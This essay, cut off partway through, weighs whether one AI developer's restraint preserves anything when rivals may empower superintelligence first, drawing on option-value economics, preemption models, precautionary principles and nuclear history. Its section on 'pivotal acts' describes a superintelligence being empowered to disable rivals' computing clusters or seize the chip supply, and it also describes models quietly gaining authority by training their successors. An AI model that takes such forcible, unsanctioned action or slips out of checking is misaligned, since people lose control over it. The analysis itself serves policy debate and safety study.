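# Whether one developer's restraint counts as waiting when rivals may empower superintelligence first

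## The claim that holding back is not waiting

People who urge caution about very powerful artificial intelligence say that a careful developer or government should wait before taking a step that nobody can reverse. The replacement argument is that holding back is not waiting, because waiting keeps the question open. On this view, a developer that holds back while others carry on leaves the decision to them, and a rival will then take the same step and do it worse. Some people conclude that the cautious should act first.

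### An example

Suppose a company has built an AI system far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work. The company could, for instance, put the system in charge of a country's cyber defences or all of the company's AI research this month. Its engineers expect the system to behave well but cannot demonstrate that it will, and they would like two years to find out. A rival that spends less on safety is six months behind.

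Without the rival, the company would lose only the benefits the system would have brought during the two years. But the rival will have an equally capable system after about six months and is less willing to wait, so for the other eighteen months the decision is no longer the company's alone.

Some invented figures show how much a rival can affect the decision. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 per cent if the company acts now, 5 per cent if it acts after two more years of work, and 40 per cent if the rival acts. With no rival, holding back is better because the risk is 5 per cent instead of 20. If the rival is certain to go ahead, holding back means a 40 per cent risk and acting now means 20. The two choices carry equal risk when the chance *p* that the rival goes ahead is about 43 per cent (5 + 35*p* = 20). But this assumes that acting first stops the rival. If it does not, and each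 puts its own system in charge of something, the combined risk is 1 − (0.8 × 0.6), or 52 per cent, which is worse than the 40 per cent risk if only the rival acts.

### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Empowering one means giving it the ability or authority to settle large matters in ways that may be hard to reverse. *Introducing Plan A*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes an example from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Around 2040, once people are very sure that their AIs are trustworthy, governments hand them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Presidents and party leaders still make day-to-day policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses if ordered to launch them for no reason.

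Empowerment can also happen gradually, without any formal act. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research nonprofit Resolution and formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, described one route to Tom Reed in the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* (2026). People can usually judge and correct a model's work while the model is below human level, but above that level, models increasingly supply the feedback that trains their successors.

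Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend. Irving thinks the leading companies' plans for it could succeed. These plans combine training models to have good character, using AI to supervise AI, and monitoring for bad behaviour. But he thinks nobody has a strong argument that this combination will work on a superintelligence, because all the evidence so far comes from systems still below human level in important respects. He expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, though he allows that it could take ten or twenty.

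A careful developer would want time because, as Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, safety progress takes time, and a civilisation that lacks enough of it at one stage to make the next stage safe will fail. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that a very small risk requires many years of slowdown. That is far longer than the United States' lead over China, meaning the time China needs to reach the capability the United States has now. If Lifland is right, no leader has a long enough lead to provide the necessary time, and the two-year pause in the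 example is too short even without considering the rival.

In a race, developers or states each speed up for fear that another will empower superintelligence first. All of them may dislike the pace, yet each can reason that slowing down alone would change only who does it first.

### The premises

Set out in full, the replacement argument has five premises.

1. If the careful actor holds back, a rival will probably go ahead.
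2. The rival's result would be worse.
3. By acting first, the careful actor would prevent that result or improve it.
4. No third course does better.
5. People should judge options by their outcomes, whoever brings those outcomes about.

The conclusion is that caution itself favors acting. The argument needs all five premises. Four are claims about what would happen, which evidence can support or undermine, and the fifth is a claim about ethics.

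Premise 1 must mean that the rival will go ahead before the careful actor's pause would have ended. If the rival will not go ahead for ten years, a two-year pause is real waiting for its whole length. Anthropic has asserted something close to this premise about its own industry. In June 2026, The Journal reported the company's view that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. There is some support for that forecast in the rivals' behavior. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, refused to join other companies' push to slow down, citing liability and competition.

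"Worse" in premise 2 can mean two things. A rival might carelessly lose control of its system, in which case it hardly matters who the rival is, or it might keep control and use the system to dominate everyone else. Anthropic's leaders cite the first danger, from careless competitors, when they explain why the company exists, and the second, from authoritarian governments, when they explain why the United States should not stop. The same rival may not pose both dangers, since a dictatorship could keep its AI carefully under control and a company in a democracy could be careless. Anyone who invokes the premise therefore has to say which danger they mean and why the rival is the greater source of it.

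Defenders of the argument tend to give premise 3 too little attention. Being first helps only if it changes what the rival does or how much damage the rival can do, and the 52 per cent in the example is the result if neither changes. A leader might alter the outcome gently, by publishing safety methods that the rival then adopts, or by force, or by using its own system to build defences.

Premise 4 rules out every option except acting or holding back alone, and there are many others. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported one from the AI Futures Project, a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. Companies could also pause together, or one could pause on the condition that others follow. Irving thinks that agreement among fewer than ten people, mostly company chiefs and national leaders, might be enough to slow the frontier substantially. People can easily assume premise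 4 without noticing. In Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published in Astral Codex Ten, a supporter proposes that America and China both pause, and the opponent keeps answering as if America would pause by itself. The opponent may have good reasons to think China would refuse or cheat, which would support premise 4, but never gives them.

Someone can grant all the forecasts and still reject the conclusion by denying premise 5, holding that a developer has a duty not to build something that might kill everyone, even if a worse developer is about to break that duty. Alexander argues that a country which would welcome mutual disarmament need not scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him and responds by asking whether an employee should stay at a safety company that has decided to build a doomsday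 device, on the grounds that a competitor is building one and its own staff are more upstanding. Alexander's country keeps weapons it already has and hopes never to use, while Pace's company builds a new one that may go off by itself. Which of them a frontier AI company resembles depends partly on how likely its own system is to escape control, so even the ethical premise depends partly on a technical estimate.

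### Three strengths of the conclusion

"Acting" can mean several things, and people who use the argument do not all draw the same conclusion from it.

The mildest conclusion is to keep developing. A safety-minded company stays at the frontier because its leaving would remove a good influence and change little else. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith give the clearest company statement of this view. They call Anthropic's position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they argue, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave that ground to others. The bet makes sense only if premise 1 is true, but it depends much less on premise 3. The company need not finish first as long as its presence improves what the others do, for example by setting standards that recruits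 and customers come to expect everywhere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei himself denies that his strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

A bolder conclusion is that the careful actor should race to get as far ahead as it can, so that it has time to spend on safety when the dangerous stage arrives. This works only if the leader really stops to do that work, even as investors and generals urge it on, and if racing does not bring the dangerous stage so much closer that it uses up the time gained. Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. He resists a race among companies to finish first, though he insists that democracies must stay ahead so that authoritarian states do not build AI first. These two positions are consistent, but they need separate evidence about competitors in California and the government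 in Beijing.

The boldest version of the argument recommends a pivotal act, a decisive step that stops others from building dangerous AI. In the example, the company would empower its superintelligence to shut down the rival's computing clusters or take control of the supply of advanced chips. For premise 3 to hold in this case, the step must work, probably at the first attempt, and the company must be entitled to impose it on people who never agreed to it. The company must also trust a system that its engineers wanted two more years to check.

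Someone can accept one of these conclusions without accepting the next. An engineer may work at a frontier company because it influences safety standards, yet think it should not try to win. A minister may want her country to stay ahead and still be appalled by the idea of disabling another country's data centres. The conclusions also face different objections. Evidence that leaders never use their leads to improve safety would defeat the case for racing, but it would barely affect an engineer's reasons for working at a company if she only wants to publish safety methods.

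### Who argues for and against it

Much of the dispute in late 2026 used terms that Alexander had coined or adapted. He opposes what he calls SURA, for "Stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that safety-minded companies should stop, their employees should quit, and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever their rivals do. His first choice is Plan A, a global pause, according to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) by Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI. Alexander took the label from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but he uses it more broadly. If Plan A fails, his fallback is Plan C, in which safety-minded companies pause among themselves and use their joint lead over everyone else for alignment research. He fears that SURA would wreck this fallback,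 since the companies that stopped would have no lead to use. Amodei also opposes stopping alone. In a post of 6 December, he said that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China, and that the chances of China joining were "very low" but it was worth trying, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should ordinarily stop, and that the burden of proof is on those who carry on. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says that Plan C is in practice the same as open nationalist racing, because both assume that "we are the good guys". Irving attacks premise 4 instead. His *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) defends a conditional pause,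 in which one company stops, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if the others do not join. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by hard negotiation with China. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race whatever happens, he would have development resume, as slowly as possible without losing.

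## What waiting preserves when someone else can act

### Three meanings of waiting

When people say a developer should wait, they may mean that the developer does nothing for now, that the world stays as it is, or that the choice stays open. When no one else can act on the decision, all three are usually true. A family that puts off selling its house does nothing, still has the house, and can sell it next year.

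Once someone else can act, a developer can hold back and still lose the choice it was trying to preserve. The company in the earlier example has built a superintelligence and has a less careful rival six months behind. In January it locks its system away and begins two years of testing. That July, the rival finishes its own system and puts it in charge of a country's cyber defences. The company has held back for the full two years, so in one sense it has waited. When the tests end, it can still decide what to do with its own system, but it can no longer decide whether anyone should empower a superintelligence at all, because the rival already has.

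A rival can change the market without closing the decision about superintelligence. If it only sells a better chatbot in July, that decision is as open as before. Choices can also close without any visible change in the world, as when a government's offer to fund joint safety work expires at the end of the year. Keeping a choice open sometimes takes effort. For example, someone who wants to decide later what to do with an old forest may have to pay guards to keep loggers out in the meantime.

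So the replacement argument is right that inaction does not guarantee the choice will stay open. Inaction can still preserve the choice to some degree, and economists have worked out ways to calculate how much.

### Option value

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) for decisions about developing wild land, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older concept about people's dislike of risk. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

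Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. An owner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a piece of land. Development is irreversible, and the owner learns what it will be worth in the second period only when that period begins.

In an invented example, a dam built now would bring in 10 million in the first period. In the second, it would either be worth 50 million, with a probability of 60 per cent, or do 40 million of damage, with a probability of 40 per cent. Leaving the valley untouched is worth zero. Building now therefore has an expected value of 10 + 30 − 16, or 24 million. An owner who waits to learn which outcome will occur builds only in the good case, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 50, or 30 million. Waiting is better, even though building now has a positive expected value.

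An owner who overlooked the chance to learn would value waiting at 14 million, the average second-period benefit of a dam, and would wrongly build at once. The option value is the difference between 30 million and 14 million, or 16 million. In general, option value is the expected value of the best choice after learning minus the value of the best choice before learning. It can never be negative, because an owner can always ignore the information.

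Waiting is not always the better choice, however. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) answered a critic who had confused the option value with the whole net benefit of preserving the land. If the dam brought in 20 million in the first period instead of 10 million, building at once would be worth 34 million and be better than waiting, although the option would still be worth 16 million. They quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible step may still be the right one.

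In Fisher's model, postponing has value only because the owner learns by waiting and remains free to use the information. A rival threatens that freedom. Suppose another firm has a 50 per cent chance of damming the valley during the first period. The owner's studies are as informative as before, but the option value falls from 16 million to 8 million because half the time there will be no valley left to decide about.

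The condition about learning can fail even without a rival. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, which comes with time or separate research, from dependent learning, which comes only from going ahead with development. A company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea floor off California, but it doesn't have to clear a forest to find out whether the plants have medical uses. Where learning is dependent, the case for some development is stronger, though a few exploratory wells may be enough.

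Superintelligence probably involves both kinds. Researchers can get better at checking AI systems by working on weaker ones, which is independent learning. But, as Irving warns, evidence from weaker systems may not be enough, and researchers may be able to learn some facts about a superintelligence only once one exists. If so, the careful developer would learn less than it hopes from two years without building one. That gives it a reason to build a system for study, which is very different from giving the system power.

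### Preemption

The firm that might dam the valley was a fixed risk, like bad weather. But real rivals watch each other, and each may speed up because it expects the other to. Economists call acting early to get ahead of a rival "preemption".

The standard account is Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), which Hoppe explains step by step in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (2002). In their model, two identical firms can each adopt a new technology. The cost of adopting falls over time, which gives them a reason to wait, but the first firm to adopt takes business from the other and gains more than the second will. In an earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum, each firm had to fix its adoption date at the outset, and the firm with the earlier date did better. Fudenberg and Tirole let the firms change their plans over time.

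Suppose year five is the best time for either firm to move first. A firm that expects its rival to move then does better by moving slightly earlier. The rival can work this out, so it plans to move slightly earlier still. The planned date keeps moving earlier until going first is worth no more than going second.

In an invented example, adopting first is worth 2 in year one, 4 in year two, and so on up to 10 in year five, while adopting second is worth 4. One firm adopts in year two, and each ends up with 4. If one firm could make a binding promise not to adopt first, the other would wait until year five and get 10, and the firm that promised would still get 4. Competition therefore eliminates a gain of 6 without making either firm better off.

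This result supports part of the replacement argument, since it shows how fear of being second can make sensible people act too early. But it also weakens the case for going first, because someone who values being first at 10 assumes that the leader can choose when to act, which isn't possible in a race.

Even in theory, rivals do not always race. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms can adopt late in equilibrium, meaning that neither has a reason to change its plan. In Hoppe's model, nobody knows whether the technology works until one firm tries it and everyone sees the result. The firms race if it will probably work, but if success is unlikely enough, each prefers to let the other go first and learn from its experience. A small fall in the chance of success can turn the race into a waiting game and leave both firms better off.

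In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (2002) found that rivals competing for a winner-takes-all patent may hold back research for longer than they would if they cooperated, because each is afraid of setting off a patent race. Fear of preemption therefore does not necessarily destroy the value of delay.

The record of ordinary industries is mixed too. Hoppe notes that the basic oxygen furnace, a major improvement in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but no large American producer adopted it until 1964. But a study of American newspapers in the 1960s found that a paper whose only local competitor had closed was less likely to buy modern presses, which suggests that competition had been hurrying publishers. In a study of 50 markets, almost half of the pioneers failed, and later entrants did better on average. These cases show that competition does not always lead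 to a race, but in all of them the second firm could survive the first firm's mistakes.

Waiting may have little value in a race to superintelligence. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the winner dominates and a failure ruins everybody. In a simplified form, let *V* be the prize, *p* the chance of ruin and *D* the harm it would do. If the other side is going to deploy anyway, going first is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* and going second is worth −*pD*. The difference is (1 − *p*)*V*, which does not depend on *D*, so a larger disaster does not make anyone more willing to wait. Tan puts the value of waiting in such a race at effectively zero, and finds that a larger disaster widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss.

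The cancellation depends on three strong assumptions, namely that the winner takes nearly everything, that the other side is going ahead regardless, and that the risk is the same whoever goes first. If the careful actor's system is safer than the rival's, the risk of ruin no longer cancels and favours acting. If acting first fails to stop the rival, the world runs both risks, which favours holding back. Tan's model also starts with the race already under way. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the period before a race. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned system would outweigh the advantage of being first.

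### A test for when to wait

A simple test brings these considerations together. It is only an illustration and comes from none of the works above. It uses four numbers:

- *a* is the chance of a good outcome if the careful actor acts now.
- *b* is the chance if it acts after preparing.
- *r* is the chance if the rival acts first.
- *h* is the chance that the rival moves during the wait.

Acting now gives *a*. Waiting gives *b* if the rival does not move and *r* if it does, so on average it gives (1 − *h*)*b* + *hr*. As long as *b* is greater than *r*, waiting is better when

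*h* < (*b* − *a*) / (*b* − *r*).

The top of the fraction is what preparation adds. The bottom is what a prepared actor would lose if the rival got in first.

| Case | *a* | *b* | *r* | Waiting is better if *h* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless rival | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Slightly careless rival | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Rival as safe as the careful actor is today | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
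| Careless rival, whom acting first stops only half the time | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If the rival is careless, the careful actor should wait unless the rival is more likely than not to move. If the rival is only slightly careless, the careful actor should wait even if there is a three-in-four chance that the rival will move. The same arithmetic gave a limit of about 43 per cent in the earlier example, where the risks were 20, 5 and 40 per cent.

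When *r* equals *a*, waiting is better than acting now unless the rival is certain to move, in which case the two are equally good. People can easily make the wrong comparison when they judge whether the rival's result would be worse. A careful company may be right that the rival would do a worse job than it could do itself after two years of preparation, but that justifies acting now only if the rival would also do worse than the company would today, with its tests unfinished.

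The last row of the table covers the case where acting first often fails to stop the rival. The 0.6 is the average of 0.7, when the rival stops, and 0.5, when it carries on and its system determines the outcome. If a good outcome requires both systems to behave well, as in the earlier calculation of a 52 per cent risk, its chance when the rival carries on is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. This lowers *a* to about 0.53 and raises the limit to 0.94. An actor who doubts that it can stop the rival therefore has much less reason to hurry.

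The test can also favour speed. If the actor learns nothing from preparing, *b* equals *a*, the limit is zero, and any chance that a worse rival will move is a reason to go first. Someone who thinks a superintelligence's safety can be judged only once it is working should expect little from waiting.

The length of the wait also matters. In the example, the rival needs six months to catch up, so a five-month pause carries almost no risk of losing the choice. Nearly any improvement in safety would justify it, even if a two-year pause would fail the test. Once the lead has run out, the actor should keep waiting as long as the monthly gain in *b* is greater than *b* − *r* multiplied by the monthly chance that the rival moves.

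Suppose *b* starts at 0.70 and rises by one percentage point a month, *r* is 0.50, and the rival has a 3 per cent chance of moving each month. At first, another month of waiting gains a full point, against an expected loss of 0.03 × 0.20, or 0.6 of a point. That loss grows as the actor's preparations improve, because the actor has more to lose if the rival moves first, so the actor should stop waiting after about 13 months, when *b* reaches 0.83. The whole delay raises the chance of a good outcome only from 0.70 to about 0.72, because the rival will have moved in roughly a third of cases.

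Rivals therefore reduce the value of waiting but don't necessarily remove it. All four numbers are guesses, and *h* is especially hard to estimate. It depends on how long real leads are, and it may change when the rival sees the careful actor hold back.

### The precautionary principle

People who distrust any such numbers often appeal instead to the precautionary principle, the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, quotes a weak version from the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version, in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. By that standard, a company that cannot show its superintelligence to be safe should not empower it.

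Sunstein objects that the strong form "leads in no direction at all". Regulation, doing nothing and every step in between carry risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids them all. A careful developer faces the same problem, because empowering its system might lead to catastrophe, and so might leaving the decision to its rival.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. One cause is loss aversion. People feel a loss from the status quo much more sharply than an equal gain they never receive, so they take precautions against change and neglect the dangers of leaving things alone.

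Whether acting now counts as a precaution or a hazard therefore depends on the baseline, meaning what would happen if the developer did nothing. This is easy to confuse with the world as it is today. If the careless rival from the table has an 80 per cent chance of moving, acting now gives a 30 per cent chance of a bad outcome and holding back gives 42 per cent. Compared with today's world, in which nobody has empowered a superintelligence, both courses add a large risk, and a strong precautionary principle rules out both. Compared with what would happen if the developer did nothing, acting now lowers the risk by 12 points. If the rival has only a 20 per cent chance of moving, holding back gives an 18 per cent chance of a bad outcome, so acting now raises the risk by 12 points.

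Defenders of the principle have answered Sunstein by narrowing it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner bases his version on the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* article, his conditions for using the rule are that nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, people care little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, that minimum is acceptable, the other options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel gives another summary, in which the precaution must impose little burden and ensure that the catastrophe will not happen.

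Restraint by one developer gives no such assurance. If the rival goes ahead, the worst outcome of holding back is a catastrophe, as it is for acting now, so maximin favors neither. If the developer instead applies maximin to the chances of a good outcome, acting gets 0.7 and waiting gets 0.5 in its worst case, so the rule favors going first, even though people associate it with caution. Gardiner's version supports a joint pause much better than a lone one, because holding back comes close to meeting its conditions only when every serious rival also stops.

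Another rule is minimax regret, under which people choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. It can lead to a different choice than maximin. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying and a chemical might save it. The chemical does some harm, and the lake may recover or die whatever anyone does. Someone following maximin would leave the lake alone, because the worst outcome is to add the chemical and lose the lake anyway. Under minimax regret they would add it, because failing to save a lake that the chemical would have saved is a larger mistake than adding the chemical to no benefit.

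Minimax regret rates acting now and waiting equally when the rival is careless. Acting now falls short of the better choice by 0.2 if the rival would not have moved, and waiting falls short by 0.2 if the rival moves. If the rival is only slightly careless, waiting falls short by at most 0.05, so the rule favours waiting. In effect, the rule treats the rival as equally likely to move or not, which reintroduces the probability estimate its users hoped to avoid.

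Steel does not think Gardiner's version answers Sunstein. Nearly every sensible rule recommends a precaution that has little downside and is sure to work, but real decisions are seldom so easy. He also rejects an attempt to save the principle by considering one danger at a time. A doctor who gives antibiotics before surgery to prevent infection must also consider the risk of drug-resistant bacteria. A developer that counts only the risk from its own system makes a similar omission.

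His own solution is proportionality, which has two parts, according to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not recommend against a precaution it also recommends. Efficiency means preferring cheaper precautions to more expensive ones.

Consistency also depends on the baseline. Take the rule that nobody should follow a course that could plausibly end in catastrophe. If the baseline is today's world, the rule forbids empowering the system, but it also forbids holding back if a rival is likely to take over, so it fails Steel's test. If the baseline is what would happen if the developer did nothing, holding back adds no danger and the rule is consistent. But it is consistent only because the baseline already includes the rival's catastrophe, and this doesn't show that holding back makes anyone safer. A developer who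 expects the rival to move could use the same baseline to describe its own dangerous step as a precaution. Efficiency would then require the developer to look for a less burdensome and less drastic option, such as an agreement to pause together, before taking that step.

### The stages of holding back

So far "acting" has meant one big step, but in practice there are at least three points where a developer can hold back. It can decline to build a superintelligence. It can build one but not deploy it, studying the system in isolation without putting it to work inside or outside the company. Or it can deploy the system as an adviser or assistant but not grant it authority, so that people must approve its decisions before they take effect.

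The stages matter because a rival may remove the option to wait at one stage but not another. If the rival builds a superintelligence in July, nobody can any longer choose a world without one. But if the rival only studies its system, people can still decide whether to deploy a superintelligence, and if it only sells advice, they can still decide whether to give one authority. The chance *h* therefore differs between stages. It might be 90 per cent for building, 70 per cent for deployment and 20 per cent for granting authority. With a limit of 50 per cent throughout, holding back would fail the test for building and deployment but pass it for authority. In a real case, the other three numbers would also change from stage to stage.

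How much this helps depends on where the danger comes from. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a technology race with AI companies in mind. In the model, danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, as if disaster strikes when the most advanced firm crosses an unknown threshold. A firm that stops developing can keep earning money from what it has already built without adding to the danger. Only the leader's position matters, so a follower adds no danger even if it is close behind.

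If that is right, a developer that builds a superintelligence and then locks it away has held back too late. The only restraint that helps is to stop building. It helps most when the leader stops, because nobody then crosses a new threshold until the follower passes the point where the leader stopped. If the leader is six months ahead, its pause delays new thresholds by about six months, even if the rival never slows down. A pause by the follower doesn't delay them at all if the leader continues.

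If the danger lies mainly in use, building a system without deploying it becomes much more attractive. Like drilling an exploratory well for oil, it allows the dependent learning that Fisher and Hanemann describe, without committing anyone to rely on the system. A company might learn in a few months of isolated testing what it could not have learned from any amount of work on weaker systems. But it would then have a finished system, and investors and government may press the company to use it.

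Research on business decisions also treats trying and committing as separate steps. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares waiting, piloting and full deployment for companies considering AI. In its model, faster progress can be a reason to postpone full deployment, above all when a company would find its first system hard to replace and when a pilot teaches skills that carry over to later systems. The opposite holds when a company learns most from full deployment, or when the current system already pays well. The model leaves out the danger to everyone else, but it shows how piloting can bring much of the benefit of going ahead while leaving the decision to commit open.

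The distinction between deploying a system and granting it authority is the hardest to maintain. A minister who always follows an AI's advice has kept the right to refuse, but the system is making the decisions. The same can happen inside a developer if a model supplies the feedback that trains its successors and nobody can check that feedback. A rival that hands over more decisions may work faster, which pressures the careful developer to do the same.

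Whether a rival can remove this last choice altogether depends on how much authority it gives its AI. If a foreign government lets an AI run its ministries, other governments can still refuse to do the same. They might be poorer or slower, but they would see how the experiment turned out, as firms do in Hoppe's waiting game. If the rival's system gains the means to disarm other countries or control their supply of computer chips, those countries lose that choice and most others.

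## Nuclear and biological weapons: would the rival have gone ahead?

The case for waiting depends heavily on the chance that a rival will move first. Nobody can yet check a forecast of that kind about superintelligence, but historians can check some forecasts about earlier weapons. In the twentieth century, Western governments had to decide whether to build or keep the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and biological weapons, each of which they thought an enemy might build too. Records and witnesses from the other side have since shown what the enemy was doing.

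### The atomic bomb

Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Germany still had some of the world's leading physicists, and it soon controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. Scientists in Britain and the United States, many of them refugees, feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, shared that fear. Miller's *leaving manhatten project* (2005) quotes a 1985 article in which Rotblat recalled convincing himself that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was for the Allies to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never meant the Allies to use theirs, even against Germany. Under his plan, the Allies could finish their bomb soon after Germany and still deter it, provided Germany had not won the war in the meantime.

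Germany was not racing to build a bomb. Early in 1942, army officials there concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they gave up control of the research. German physicists carried on with a small reactor project, which never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. That same year the United States set up the Manhattan Project, the enormous programme that built the first atomic bombs. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos seized physicists' papers in Strasbourg that gave the Allies firm evidence of how far the German work had progressed.

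Rotblat had begun to have doubts before then. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Rotblat also noticed how slowly the work was going, and reasoned that if the Americans needed so long, the Germans were unlikely to get there first. A developer can learn something about a rival without spying, from the difficulty of its own work, but the inference is not conclusive. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him explaining that he stayed because the Germans might have found a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project long before, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain. Holdren's *Retrospective* says Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it became clear that Germany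 would not succeed.

The project continued. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Rotblat had asked colleagues why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the theory was right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought all these people together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, so his departure could not start a debate.

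Germany would not have built a bomb even if the Allies had never started their own project, so restraint would not have exposed them to a German one. But nobody in Britain or America could have known that in 1941, and if they had held back and Germany had built a bomb, they might have lost the war. Their fear of a German bomb justified starting the project. By the end of 1944 it no longer justified continuing, and a different argument was needed, such as the one about Japan. The Manhattan Project had people assigned to investigate Germany's progress, but no one in charge treated their findings as a reason to stop.

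Finishing the bomb also helped create a new rival. Soviet scientists had already been working on a bomb on a small scale, but according to The New York Review of Books, Stalin authorised a crash programme immediately after Hiroshima.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, points out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that most American atomic scientists had predicted at the end of the war that the Soviets would need four or five years. The Soviets took four years and six weeks. Most officials and members of Congress were still astonished, because they had forgotten the estimate or never heard it, and they thought of the Soviet Union as technologically backward.

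Some of them wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which officials called the Super. An atomic bomb would set off nuclear fusion in it, and it might be a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb alone. Members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear work, estimated that one such bomb would obliterate 100 square miles or more, in a memorandum published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The bomb's supporters, above all the physicist Edward Teller, argued that the Soviets were bound to build one eventually, and that if the United States held back, it would be a second-class power at best and at worst might as well surrender. They feared that only the Soviets would have the weapon, not that the Soviets would build it more carelessly than Americans would.

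#### The committee's advice

The commission asked its scientific advisers, and eight of the nine met on 29 and 30 October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos during the war. The General Advisory Committee (1949) judged that an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. But it warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked, so the United States could not explore the weapon without developing it. All eight advisers present thought it would be wrong to begin an all-out effort at that time.

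The committee members disagreed about how firm the commitment not to develop the Super should be. Six, including Oppenheimer, signed a majority annex recommending that the United States renounce it unconditionally. They thought it could become "a weapon of genocide" and that the danger to humanity outweighed any military advantage. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a minority annex that called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to say that starting such a programme was wrong, and to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build the weapon.

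Both groups considered what would happen if the Soviets went ahead anyway. The majority replied that "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them", and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. Fermi and Rabi agreed about the stockpile and added that, even without inspections, other countries could probably detect the tests of anyone who broke the pledge.

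The majority also thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would produce the weapon within a decade. This was a poor forecast, since they produced it in six years. But the majority's argument did not depend on that forecast, because the committee had explained why a Soviet success would not be a disaster.

The members still wanted the United States to strengthen its atomic arsenal. They recommended making more material for atomic bombs, developing atomic weapons for the battlefield, and continuing work on "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion makes the fission more efficient. Their advice also reflected the poor hydrogen bomb designs of the day. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the report's tone would have been different if they had known what they knew by early 1951.

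President Truman rejected the advice and announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the Super would continue.

#### What the Soviets were doing

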